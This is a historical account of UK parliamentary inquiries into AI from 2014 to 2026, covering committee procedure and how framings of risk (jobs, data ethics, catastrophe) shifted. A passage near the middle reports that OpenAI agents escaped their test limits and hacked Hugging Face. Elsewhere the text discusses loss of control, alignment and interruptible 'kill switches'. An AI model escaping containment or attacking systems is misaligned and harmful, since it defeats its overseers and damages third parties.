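# UK parliamentary inquiries on artificial intelligence, 2014–2026: how views of risk changed

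## How parliamentary inquiries work and what their records show

Committees of the UK Parliament have held inquiries into artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016. In an inquiry, a group of members from several parties investigates one subject, takes evidence, mostly in public, and usually finishes with a report to the government, which usually replies. Parliament has two chambers, the House of Commons, with 650 elected members of Parliament (MPs), and the House of Lords, whose members (peers) mostly hold appointed seats for life. Both have examined AI, separately and jointly. Historians can use the dated questions, transcripts, reports and replies to trace what politicians and the experts they chose thought the danger was, and when. The early inquiries focused on robots, skills and the ethics of data. In November 2026 a Commons committee asked for legal powers to halt the deployment of AI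 models.

### Who holds inquiries

Most of this record comes from select committees, the cross-party committees that each House appoints to take evidence and publish reports. In the Commons, one such committee shadows each government department. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, it has up to 11 members, who examine the department's spending, policies and administration. MPs elect its chair. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which produced the November 2026 report, had seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Ministers and others on the government payroll cannot be members, according to *Select committees* by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Ministers instead give evidence to inquiries and must later respond to their reports.

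Lords committees are organised by subject rather than by government department. Permanent ones, such as the Communications and Digital Committee, cover a broad field, and the House reappoints them every session. The Lords also sets up special inquiry committees, formerly called "ad hoc" committees, which investigate a single issue, report within about a year and then dissolve. Joint committees have members from both Houses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, has six from each.

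All these bodies can "send for persons, papers and records", but this power does not apply to MPs, peers or ministers, and the Institute for Government says it is generally accepted that committees cannot enforce it on anyone else. They rely instead on witnesses' goodwill and fear of looking evasive. This matters more than usual for AI, because most of the companies that build the leading models are headquartered in the United States or China.

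An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a different kind of body, although its name and reports can cause confusion. Backbenchers and peers who share an interest set up these informal groups, which have "no official status within Parliament", according to UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*. An APPG cannot summon anyone, and the government does not have to reply to it. Outside organisations often pay for and run these groups. The consultancy Big Innovation Centre provides the secretariat of the APPG on AI, and its chief executive is listed as a participant in *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025), the firm's record of one meeting. Groups must declare sums above £1,500 a year from a single source, according to King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups a guide for researchers*. w4mp's *Guide to All Party Parliamentary Groups*, written for people who work for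 MPs, warns that an outside sponsor may also co-write a group's reports.

The Commons tightened the rules for APPGs in 2023, after an inquiry by its Committee on Standards into their transparency and openness to influence. PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024) lists the requirements in force since 31 March 2024: four officers, at least 20 members, no MP as an officer of more than six groups, and no secretariat that a foreign government provides or funds. The groups that took up long-term AI risk before then worked under looser rules. An APPG report is good evidence of what a few members and their sponsors wanted Parliament to discuss, but poor evidence of what Parliament thought.

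### From choice of subject to government reply

Commons committees choose their own subjects within their remit, while special inquiries in the Lords are chosen from competing proposals. The Lords Liaison Committee, which recommends the subjects, received 41 proposals for 2026. Its *Decisions Document* (2025) records that it shortlisted seven, including "Artificial intelligence and Society" from Lord Rook, and then picked childhood vaccination, national resilience, numeracy and the Domestic Abuse Act 2021. According to Hansard (2025), the official report of debates, the committee's chair, Lord Gardiner of Kimble, told the House that the criteria included a fit with other committees' current work and a subject that members could finish in ten months. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was already taking evidence on AI that autumn, so the rejection need not mean indifference. In January 2026,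 according to Hansard (2026), Lord Pitkeathley cited *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and asked how ministers were preparing "in the absence of a specialist AI committee this year".

Once a committee has a subject, it publishes a call for written evidence containing its terms of reference, which are the questions it wants answered. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) is typical. The House appointed the committee on 29 June 2017 and told it to report by 31 March 2018. On 19 July the committee published eleven questions, gave respondents seven weeks and asked for submissions of no more than six pages. Anyone may respond to such a call. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), which covers Commons committees, asks only for material relevant to the terms of reference, so the questions shape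 the evidence before any witness speaks. Committees publish most of what they receive, though they may decline a submission or withhold it.

Witnesses give oral evidence by invitation. Members and staff read the written submissions, invite some of the people who sent them, and look for others to fill the gaps, so some witnesses have submitted nothing beforehand. Hearings consist of questions and answers, without slides and usually without opening statements. Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from being sued or prosecuted over what they say, but deliberately misleading a committee is a contempt of the House. Transcripts are published within days, at first uncorrected, and can contain small errors. In an October 2025 transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, a witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI,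 appears as an employee of the "Ada Lovelace Foundation".

Committees may also appoint specialist advisers, often academics, and pay them by the day. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee appointed the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge to advise its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An adviser's influence is hard to trace because their advice does not go into the published evidence.

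Committees draft their reports in private. Members first discuss an outline, known as the "heads of report", which UK Parliament's *Select committee reports* describes as often vital for giving staff the political input they need. Staff then write the draft, and the chair presents it as his or her own. According to UK Parliament's *Considering and amending reports*, members suggest amendments and the chair tries to settle differences informally. If that fails, the committee goes through the text paragraph by paragraph and votes. The formal minutes, which the committee prints with the report, include these votes and any alternative draft that it votes down, though both are rare. The chair votes only to break a tie, and an eleven-member committee needs three members present to meet formally.

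By convention, the government then has two months to reply, but nobody can enforce this. When an MP complained to the Commons in June 2026 about a missing response from the health department, the Chair replied, "I have no power to compel the Department to produce a response" (Hansard, *Point of Order*). A debate may follow, but its timing depends on the parliamentary calendar. The Lords debated its committee's February 2024 report on large language models in November 2024, after a general election had brought in a new government. Elections also cut Commons inquiries short, since select committees there cease to exist when Parliament dissolves. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its AI report just before the 2024 dissolution. Its notice, carried by WiredGov as *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, addresses the recommendations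 to "whoever is in Government after the General Election".

Committees can depart from this sequence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry on 13 October 2026 with oral evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence later that day. The committee made no general call for written evidence at the start. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it said it would issue narrower calls for particular strands and keep the inquiry open. It published its first report five weeks after the hearing. Without an open call at the outset, the record gives researchers less indication of what the committee chose not to pursue.

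### Three framings of AI risk

A framing is an account of what kind of problem AI is. It affects who counts as an expert and which remedies seem natural. Three framings recur across the inquiries.

The jobs framing treats AI as a change in the labour market. The main questions are which work machines will take over, who will gain, and how everyone else will earn a living. The 2017 call for evidence, for example, invited comments on "jobs, education and retraining needs". The usual witnesses are labour economists, employers, trade unionists and the ministers responsible for business and work. The Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), finished taking evidence in July 2026 with a panel of three ministers. The typical remedy is public money for skills and retraining.

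In the data ethics framing, the problem is how organisations use data and algorithms on people, and the main concerns are privacy, consent, bias, transparency and accountability. The 2017 committee asked when "black boxing", the use of systems whose workings nobody can inspect, is acceptable. David Leslie, a professor of ethics, technology and society who appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is a typical witness. A typical remedy is a compulsory register of the algorithms that public bodies use, with penalties for those that refuse to comply. Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* attributes this proposal to the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee.

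The catastrophic risk framing concerns harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse, caused by deliberate misuse of AI or by loss of control, in which systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Existential risk is the part of it that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about this kind of risk on 30 November 2026. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he described companies "beginning to use AI to improve AI, without humans in the loop" and asked about the country's defences. A witness on this kind of risk might be Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the author of a book on superintelligence, whom the Joint Committee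 on Human Rights heard in December 2025. As remedies, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Byrne's committee, calls for a legal right of access to models, a power to restrict or halt their deployment, and an international convention.

Inquiries mix these framings, and a committee's vocabulary is a poor guide to which one it is using. Counting how often a committee used the word "safety", for example, would show little about what it feared. The 2017 question on ethics listed safety between consent and diversity, whereas the title of the 2026 report pairs it with security. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), calls AI safety an emerging concept and notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

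### Five questions to ask of an inquiry

For any given risk, the published documents allow five checks.

1. Was it in the terms of reference? None of the eleven questions of 2017 names catastrophe or loss of control. Anyone who wanted to raise either had to fit it under another heading, such as the one about AI's development over the next 20 years.
2. Was it heard? Written and oral evidence need separate treatment here. A submission proves that somebody cared enough to write, while an invitation took a decision by the committee. Members' own questions count as well, especially where no witness had prompted them.
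3. Was it cited? Committees footnote the evidence they use. In *Guardrails for growth*, the claim that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks rests on answers from the committee's own hearings. The passage on rogue actors and biological weapons rests on the annual threat update from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, which is not evidence to the inquiry at all. A footnote may also point to a view that the committee goes on to reject.
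4. Did it lead to a recommendation? A committee can describe a danger at length and then ask for nothing, or only for further monitoring. Reports list their conclusions and recommendations together at the end, and only the recommendations call for action.
5. Did the government accept it? Replies often agree with the aim and point to existing policy, which is less than acceptance. For *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the two months run to January 2027. Ministers can also move outside the formal reply: twelve days after publication, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

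A risk that appears in an inquiry's recommendations but not in its terms of reference probably came from witnesses or committee members. If witnesses raised a risk repeatedly and the report omits it, that suggests the committee decided to leave it out or its members disagreed about it.

### Limits of the record

Committee members negotiate the wording of their reports and value unanimity because it gives recommendations more weight with ministers. A sentence they can all sign may be weaker than what several of them believe. For example, in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025), the committee's chair, Lord Alton, recalled opening a session with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats. The summary of the committee's agreed report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*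 (2026), concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The published text does not show whether his colleagues disagreed with him or thought the matter lay outside a human rights inquiry.

The evidence is also selective because committees choose their oral witnesses. Research on how they choose suggests caution in treating a panel as a representative sample of expert opinion. House of Commons guidance states explicitly that being listed as a witness does not imply support for a committee's conclusions.

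Reports are also hard to compare over time because committee membership changes after every election and Lords special committees disband. When two reports six years apart differ, the reason may be new members rather than changed views. Some scrutiny also happens outside inquiries. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. It came without a call for evidence or a report.

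"Elite" opinion here means the views of members of both Houses and the people they invite. It leaves out the wider public, most AI researchers, and the officials who advise ministers in private. The documents record what people were willing to say in public or sign, and members may privately have thought otherwise.

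## Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2016: robots, jobs and a first hearing for long-term risk

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, gave evidence to the Lords Digital Skills Committee in July 2014, the month his book *Superintelligence* came out. The book is about how people might lose control of machines far more capable than themselves. The House had appointed the committee, a special inquiry committee, to ask whether the British workforce was ready for a digital economy. In its report, *Make or Break* (February 2015), the committee treated automation as a problem for schools and employers, and none of its recommendations dealt with the dangers of advanced AI. It repeated an estimate that 35% of UK jobs were at risk of automation over the next 20 years. It wanted schools to teach digital literacy as a core subject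 alongside English and mathematics, and the government to treat internet access as a utility.

Thirteen months later the Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI itself, and a colleague of Bostrom's was among the witnesses.

### Why the inquiry began, and what it asked

The inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. A week earlier, AlphaGo, a program built by the London laboratory Google DeepMind, had finished a five-game match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, winning 4–1. Many researchers had regarded Go as a grand challenge for AI because it has so many possible positions, and the match became the inquiry's standard example.

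The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) explains that the committee began its inquiry after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee had asked for the statement as part of a series of "evidence checks" on departments. Members also worried that policymakers tend to study a new technology when it is already too late to shape it. They hoped their timing was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

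There was an older grievance as well. Ministers had named robotics and autonomous systems as one of Britain's "Eight Great Technologies", and in March 2015 they had promised a Leadership Council for the field. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the official web page, introduces the subject entirely through that industrial strategy. The four questions in the call for evidence have the same slant:

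1. How will robotics and AI affect the UK workforce and job market, and is the government preparing for the change in skills?
2. Is the country exploiting the social and economic opportunities?
3. Do funding, research and innovation keep the UK at the forefront, and what more should the government do?
4. What social, legal and ethical issues arise, and how should they be addressed?

The inquiry's first heading was work, and anyone worried about catastrophe had to write under the fourth. Those who did included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, which sent a joint submission. The Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between the Oxford institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, also sent its own. The committee received 67 submissions in all, including some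 from manufacturers, universities, the Law Society and a group of 61 primary school children. *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), submitted for the futurist think tank Transpolitica, answered the committee's questions in turn. The committee took its working definition of AI from this submission: statistical tools and algorithms that form software specialised in a single task.

The 12 oral witnesses were a more conventional group, mostly academics, research funders or people from industry. The committee heard from no ministers and, although the inquiry put jobs first, no trade unionists. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 gave evidence on autonomous weapons. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, another witness, worked on the long-term consequences of AI.

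### The hearing of 24 May 2016

Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative chair, opened by quoting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and said others thought general AI was still decades off. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), she then asked Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, what could realistically be expected. He replied that narrow AI was already in phones and on Facebook, while general AI was "an extremely long way away". Two questions later, Blackwood asked how to overcome "potential fears and misunderstandings". At this point she seems to have considered public alarm at least as much of a problem as the technology.

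Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked whether people feared the creation of an entity "that we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, found the fear understandable and thought that testing and regulation would deal with it. Dowd then asked how anyone could ensure that a system that keeps learning learns what its makers intended. Jennings said engineers could already prove that fixed software would do certain things and avoid others, if they paid for the best techniques. For software that adapts, he said, doing this in general was something "we do not really know how to do", and basic research was needed.

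That exchange was the first panel's most substantial on control. Graham Stringer, also Labour, then half apologised for asking the "Terminator" question: was there any danger, even in the middle distance, of AI getting out of control like the fictional weapons system Skynet? Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that the "sci-fi route" distracted from jobs and growth. Jennings thought nobody in the room would be troubled by this in their lifetime. When Stringer persisted, Nelson conceded only that the future is hard to predict, and said that good regulation would head off such scenarios. Later Dowd brought up *Star Trek* and asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Blackwood closed the panel by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

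The four scientists argued that a machine of that kind was too hard to build and too far off to matter now. None of them argued that it would be safe if somebody built one. Nelson also said that regulation would take care of it, but this is hard to reconcile with what Jennings had said a few minutes before, because a regulator cannot certify the behaviour of an adaptive system if no one knows how to verify it.

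Cotton-Barratt and Moyes gave evidence together on the next panel, and Blackwood asked them the same question about timing. Cotton-Barratt said that, across several surveys of AI researchers, the average expert saw a 50% chance of AI reaching human level in almost all domains by a date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. He cautioned that people who choose to work in a field may be optimistic about it, although they also know it better than outsiders. The 2040 to 2050 range was 24 to 34 years away, within the working lives of some of those present, which is hard to reconcile with the first panel's relaxed tone. Jennings and his colleagues had already finished giving evidence, so they did not have to explain the difference.

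Blackwood repeated the 10% figure to Moyes and asked whether it was helpful for Stephen Hawking and others to call AI potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Moyes said he had no idea about general AI. Cotton-Barratt defended the thinking behind Hawking's remark, saying that a technology that might transform society deserved attention even decades in advance, in case there were ways to make a good outcome more likely.

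Asked what legislators should do about it, he said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and Parliament should not try to write them. But he thought rules written for the next few years should still work after "possibly quite radical improvements" in what the systems could do, partly because arrangements, once made, tend to last.

He also explained why safety research should begin so far in advance. With most technologies, he said, starting decades early would be a mistake, because research gets easier once there is a working machine to study. He considered AI an exception only because its effects could be so extreme. Blackwood had asked whether research into checking the behaviour of learning systems was held back by timing or by a shortage of people, and he told her it was mostly the shortage.

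Chris Green, a Conservative, then asked how one would go about "value alignment" between a system and human moral codes, a term Cotton-Barratt had not yet used. Cotton-Barratt called it the key question for many of those concerned about AI's longer-term effects. He explained that people will still need systems to act in line with human interests once the systems are too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they do, and that researchers were still only drawing up agendas for the problem. Green wanted social scientists to work alongside computer scientists and engineers, and Cotton-Barratt agreed. Green then raised the film *Demolition Man* and the risk of governments using AI to police speech.

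Blackwood began her last question with the low level of public trust in AI, which she suggested was partly due to *Captain America: Civil War*. In reply, Cotton-Barratt returned to alignment. He said that making machines act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, and that reasonable people disagreed about which. He asked the government not to assume it would be easy, and to fund academic work or do its own studies.

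### The hearing of 28 June 2016

Blackwood again began the second session with general-purpose AI. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called it "a very distant prospect" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016), though he would give a later Commons inquiry a far graver warning. Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London who worked on AI in education, agreed that general-purpose AI was a long way off.

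Tania Mathias, a Conservative, then asked Osborne how to verify a system that plans, learns and adapts, and called this "the Hollywood question". He rejected that description and said verification was critical for his field, which had pursued slightly better scores on well-defined tasks and treated the interpretation of its algorithms as a secondary goal. He called himself a critic of deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent successes, because he thought it harder to verify than other methods. The committee thus heard from one panel that general AI was remote and that developers could not yet properly check narrow AI.

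Mathias also asked whether it was possible to build intelligence "aligned with human values". Osborne replied that the difficulty was understanding what human values are, and that progress so far had come from isolating problems with clear right and wrong answers.

Dowd questioned Dave Coplin of Microsoft about the one real case of a learning system going wrong that came up that day. Microsoft had released the chatbot Tay that spring and withdrawn it after 16 hours because users had taught it to say offensive things. Coplin admitted that Microsoft had been naive and said he would repeat the experiment with filters. Tay, which does not appear in the report, was a small public failure to do what Dowd had asked about in May, which was to make sure that a system learns what its makers intend.

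### The jobs chapter

The first full chapter of the Science and Technology Committee's report covered work and skills. Witnesses broadly agreed that robots and AI would raise productivity, particularly in manufacturing. They disagreed about the effect on employment, and the committee set out both sides at length.

The pessimists relied mainly on Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Benedikt Frey's estimate that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. The Lords had heard the same estimate in 2015. Similar research by the Bank of England put the figure at up to 15 million jobs. Deloitte, the consultancy that worked with Frey and Osborne, broke their estimate down by sector: 74% of jobs in transport and storage were at high risk, 59% in wholesale and retail, and 28% in health and social work. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte told members that jobs paying £30,000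 or less were five times more vulnerable than those paying £100,000 or more.

He also said the 35% figure covered only what technology could do. It left out public resistance, the difficulty of putting the technology in place, and whether a machine would be cheaper than a person. It therefore measured exposure to automation and was not a forecast that employment would fall by 35%. The committee included this caveat, but people who quote the figure often omit it.

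In oral evidence, Osborne argued that software can eliminate a job without doing everything the worker did. Word processors never made coffee or chatted with colleagues, he said, but they did enough to make the typing pool unnecessary. He expected driverless vehicles to replace forklift and long-distance truck drivers in the same way. He thought new work would appear, but that a truck driver who lost a job might find only a worse-paid one in services. He was therefore more worried about inequality than about mass unemployment.

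The optimists argued mainly from history. Deloitte told members that technology had destroyed about 800,000 UK jobs in 15 years and helped to create 3.5 million, which paid £10,000 a year more on average. The Global Priorities Project, which had close ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, was also reassuring about jobs. The committee quoted its point that mechanisation in the industrial revolution had not lowered employment in the long run, because unimaginable new jobs emerged.

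The committee sided with neither camp, saying that nobody could foresee how the "fourth industrial revolution" would turn out and that workers would need to retrain throughout their lives. Nearly every witness favoured improving skills, so the committee could recommend this without settling how many jobs would be lost. It criticised ministers, whose Digital Strategy, due in January 2016, had still not appeared. In July they had also announced the closure of the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, which had published scenarios for a more automated labour market.

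### What became of the long-term evidence

The report's chapter on ethics and law quotes Cotton-Barratt more often than most witnesses, but it includes only parts of his evidence.

| Subject | What Cotton-Barratt told the committee | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Date of human-level AI | Even odds by 2040–2050; perhaps 10% in the 2020s | Absent |
| AlphaGo | Nobody really knows how it outplayed the best human | Quoted, on opaque decisions |
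| Transparency | The difficulty supports a push for "meaningful transparency" | Quoted |
| Patient data | AI could help doctors, at some cost to privacy | Quoted |
| British research | The UK leads a small field | Quoted, on governance |
| Who should shape governance | AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries | Quoted from his written evidence |
| Rules for the near term | They should hold up if systems improve radically | Absent |
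| Value alignment | A key question; do not assume it is easy | Absent |

The report also changed the meaning of some of the testimony it kept, and anyone who read only the report would take Cotton-Barratt for a specialist in algorithmic transparency. In the hearing, his "small but growing research community" meant people studying how a transformative AI might turn out well or badly. The committee used the phrase as evidence that Britain was ready for the challenge of good governance in robotics and AI generally. It also cited the same answer in a footnote to support its statement that the ethical and legal matters raised by AI needed attention now, although his point had been that powerful AI deserved attention even if it was decades away.

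In his AlphaGo remark, he was also repeating an earlier witness, Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London, who had said that the neural network could not explain itself.

The joint submission from the existential-risk institutes was treated similarly. The Science and Technology Committee cited it once, for its proposal of a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. The committee also named the Oxford and Cambridge bodies as evidence of British "intellectual leadership". The word "existential" appears in the report's chapters only in the names of such bodies. The introduction quotes Hawking's warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". However, the quotation comes in a passage on whether general AI was achievable, and the committee did not say what the consequences of the mistake might be.

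The chapter covered work on loss of control, but treated it as a matter of engineering reliability. Its opening part, "Safety and Control", deals with verification and validation, which means checking that a system does what its makers intended. There the committee mentioned a "kill switch" that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were developing so that people could interrupt an AI system without it learning to avoid interruption. It also mentioned a new paper on AI safety problems by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Three members had visited DeepMind on 6 June, and the annex on the visit records a discussion of "safe exploration", meaning that a system should try things out only within fixed limits.

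The committee therefore knew about technical safety research and thought it worth citing. But the key ethical issues it listed were verification and validation, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. This list adds an engineer's concern for reliability to the data ethics framing. None of the committee's conclusions refers to general AI.

The witnesses had probably persuaded members that general AI was too remote for a report aimed at ministers. Mathias took that line in the committee's press notice, carried as Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), saying that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars* and that its present roles were narrow and specific. Changes in personnel are a less likely explanation. Blackwood left the chair in July, and only five members attended the meeting on 13 September at which the committee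 agreed the report. Dowd and Stringer, who had pressed hardest on control, were absent. But Green and Mathias, the two members who had asked about alignment, were there, with Mathias in the chair, and the minutes show that the committee agreed the text without a vote.

### "Too soon" to regulate

The committee received conflicting advice on regulation. The industry body techUK warned that over-regulation could stifle innovation, and Buckingham feared red tape "at the wrong time". Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reported that researchers and companies wanted legal and ethical rules they could plan around. Mike Wilson of the robot manufacturer ABB said that standards were falling behind the technology. Others pointed to aviation, where the public trusts airlines because a regulator oversees them and investigators examine every crash.

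The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but that scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin immediately. Jennings had argued that regulation should apply to uses such as driverless cars and not to the underlying techniques. If he was right, rules for the whole sector would be as mistaken in ten years' time as in 2016. Because the committee based its judgement on timing, it left later committees to decide whether such rules were needed.

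The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Commission would establish principles for developing and applying AI, and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". That phrase is the closest the recommendations come to addressing long-term risk, and the Commission could have relied on it to consider very powerful systems. Members would come from law, social science, philosophy, the sciences, industry, charities and the public. The Commission would work closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which the government was setting up after the committee's earlier report on big data.

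The existential-risk institutes were only partly responsible for this. The campaign group Future Advocacy made the same Warnock comparison, and Jennings praised the Warnock model at the first hearing. Nesta, an innovation charity, had its own plan for a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Cotton-Barratt himself was lukewarm when Matt Warman, a Conservative member, asked whether AI needed its own ethics council. He said the planned data science council might be the right level for now, and the question could be revisited in a few years.

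### The government's reply

The report came out on 12 October 2016, and the responses focused on its nearer-term parts. The Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had contributed evidence, highlighted transparency, lack of bias and accountability. The Royal Society (2016) pointed the same day to a review of data governance it was already conducting with the British Academy. On 21 October the Turing Institute wrote to Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's new chair. According to Tech Monitor, it welcomed the report and offered to take a leading role.

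Downing Street read the committee's report as industrial policy. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Theresa May, replied to her scientific advisers about a separate paper on robotics and AI. In her letter, published by 10 Downing Street (2016), she summarised the committee's report in one sentence, as a case for coordination through a government strategy and for skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. That sentence left out the ethical questions and the proposed Commission.

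The government published its formal response on 16 January 2017, more than a month after the conventional two-month deadline. The next day, in a Royal Society (2017) comment, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, co-chairs of the academies' data governance project, welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to establish "the best principles and the soundest regulation" for technologies like AI, though such a signal committed ministers to very little. The Digital Strategy finally appeared in March 2017, but the government never created the standing Commission at the Turing Institute. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it announced that November, was an advisory body inside a government department, with data ethics first in its name.

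## Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–2018: ethics as national strategy

In June 2017 the House of Lords gave a special inquiry committee of 13 members, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, nine months to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. The committee was halfway through its inquiry when ministers announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November.

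Some members already had reason to know the argument about long-term risk. Clement-Jones co-chaired the APPG on AI, and the Bishop of Oxford was its treasurer. On 19 July 2017, the day the committee published its call for evidence, the APPG on AI co-hosted a panel on making AI safe for humans, where Bostrom spoke, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2017). Viscount Ridley, a science writer, had debated Bostrom in Mexico in 2016.

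Secondary accounts disagree about how much evidence the committee took. The final report, *AI in the UK* (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018), lists 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses, who gave evidence in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. An earlier House of Lords notice, *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, gives 207 submissions, but counts only those accepted by then. Even the lower figure is three times the number the Commons committee received in 2016.

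The witnesses were more varied than in 2016, and included two ministers, the Information Commissioner, Citizens Advice, Privacy International, three journalists, and companies from IBM to the online grocer Ocado. Bostrom was the only witness from an institute that studied existential risk. Members visited DeepMind, and a data science company taught them to program a neural network.

### The first session, 10 October 2017

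Bostrom appeared on the first panel with Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist who later sat on the government's AI Council, and Michael Wooldridge, head of Oxford's computer science department. The committee had sent them its questions beforehand and put most of them to all three. According to the transcript in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, the questions covered AI's opportunities and risks over the coming decade, whether the government was doing enough, the labour market, data ownership, ethics and regulation, international collaboration, and the case for a national strategy.

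Bostrom began with basic research, better search engines and self-driving cars, then named surveillance, facial recognition in China and autonomous weapons as risks. Hall said most of his examples had been "pretty negative" and spoke up for the benefits to health. She wanted Britain to deal with bias, accountability for algorithms and job losses, but could say little about policy because the government review of the AI industry that she co-chaired was not due out for another five days. Wooldridge worried most about a shortage of people with advanced skills. He said an Oxford student with a doctorate in machine learning could reasonably expect to be a millionaire within a few years.

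Ridley then asked Wooldridge about his written evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Wooldridge described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines, and said it was "not in sight at the moment", though it might be possible. Lord Giddens, a sociologist, doubted it was possible. He cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols can produce sensible replies without understanding any of them. Giddens thought a machine could not master meaning without living in human society. Bostrom replied that older AI programs manipulated a symbol for "apple" but could not recognise an apple, whereas newer systems learned what apples look like from pictures and could learn to handle them.

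Bostrom did not raise extinction in his testimony, and the words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it. He came closest when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation, and he spoke of "longer-term prospects for AI" and of "radical visions" of what would follow if the field achieved its aims. He said the time might already have come to commit to making the change to an era of machine intelligence benefit all of humanity, and not just one company or nation. He added that this was not relevant to present systems and that it did not call for a law the following year.

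The Entrepreneurs Network, the think tank that first pointed out this silence, was therefore right about the main point. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published the day after the report, said that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks", although his institute's written evidence had been explicit about long-term safety. This goes too far as a description of the whole session, since Bostrom had raised surveillance and weapons within minutes.

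The format probably explains much of Bostrom's restraint. The opening question and the one about regulation both had a ten-year horizon. The session also had to finish at 4.45, and the chairman ran the last questions together. Nobody asked whether people might lose control of AI, a question MPs had asked repeatedly in May 2016. Bostrom was also cautious about jobs, and said that over ten years offshoring and online retail might displace more workers than AI would.

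Ridley quoted a passage about national leadership from the Future of Humanity Institute's written evidence. The institute had suggested that Britain commit to developing AI "for the common good", which would signal leadership in governing it. Ridley compared this with the Warnock inquiry into IVF and asked whether the country could "steal a march" by settling the ethics early. Bostrom thought that nobody could work out all the ethics of AI in advance, but that Britain could "occupy the moral high ground". He thought this might be a comparative advantage because many leading researchers wanted to work for responsible employers.

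### Where superintelligence appears in the report

The committee adopted the government's working definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks otherwise requiring human intelligence, but said that "artificial intelligence" in its report meant narrow systems unless stated otherwise. It defined artificial general intelligence as a machine that has all the intellectual capacities of a human being and could surpass them. It gave the subject two sentences and dismissed it on the grounds that there had been "little to no progress", citing Wooldridge's written evidence.

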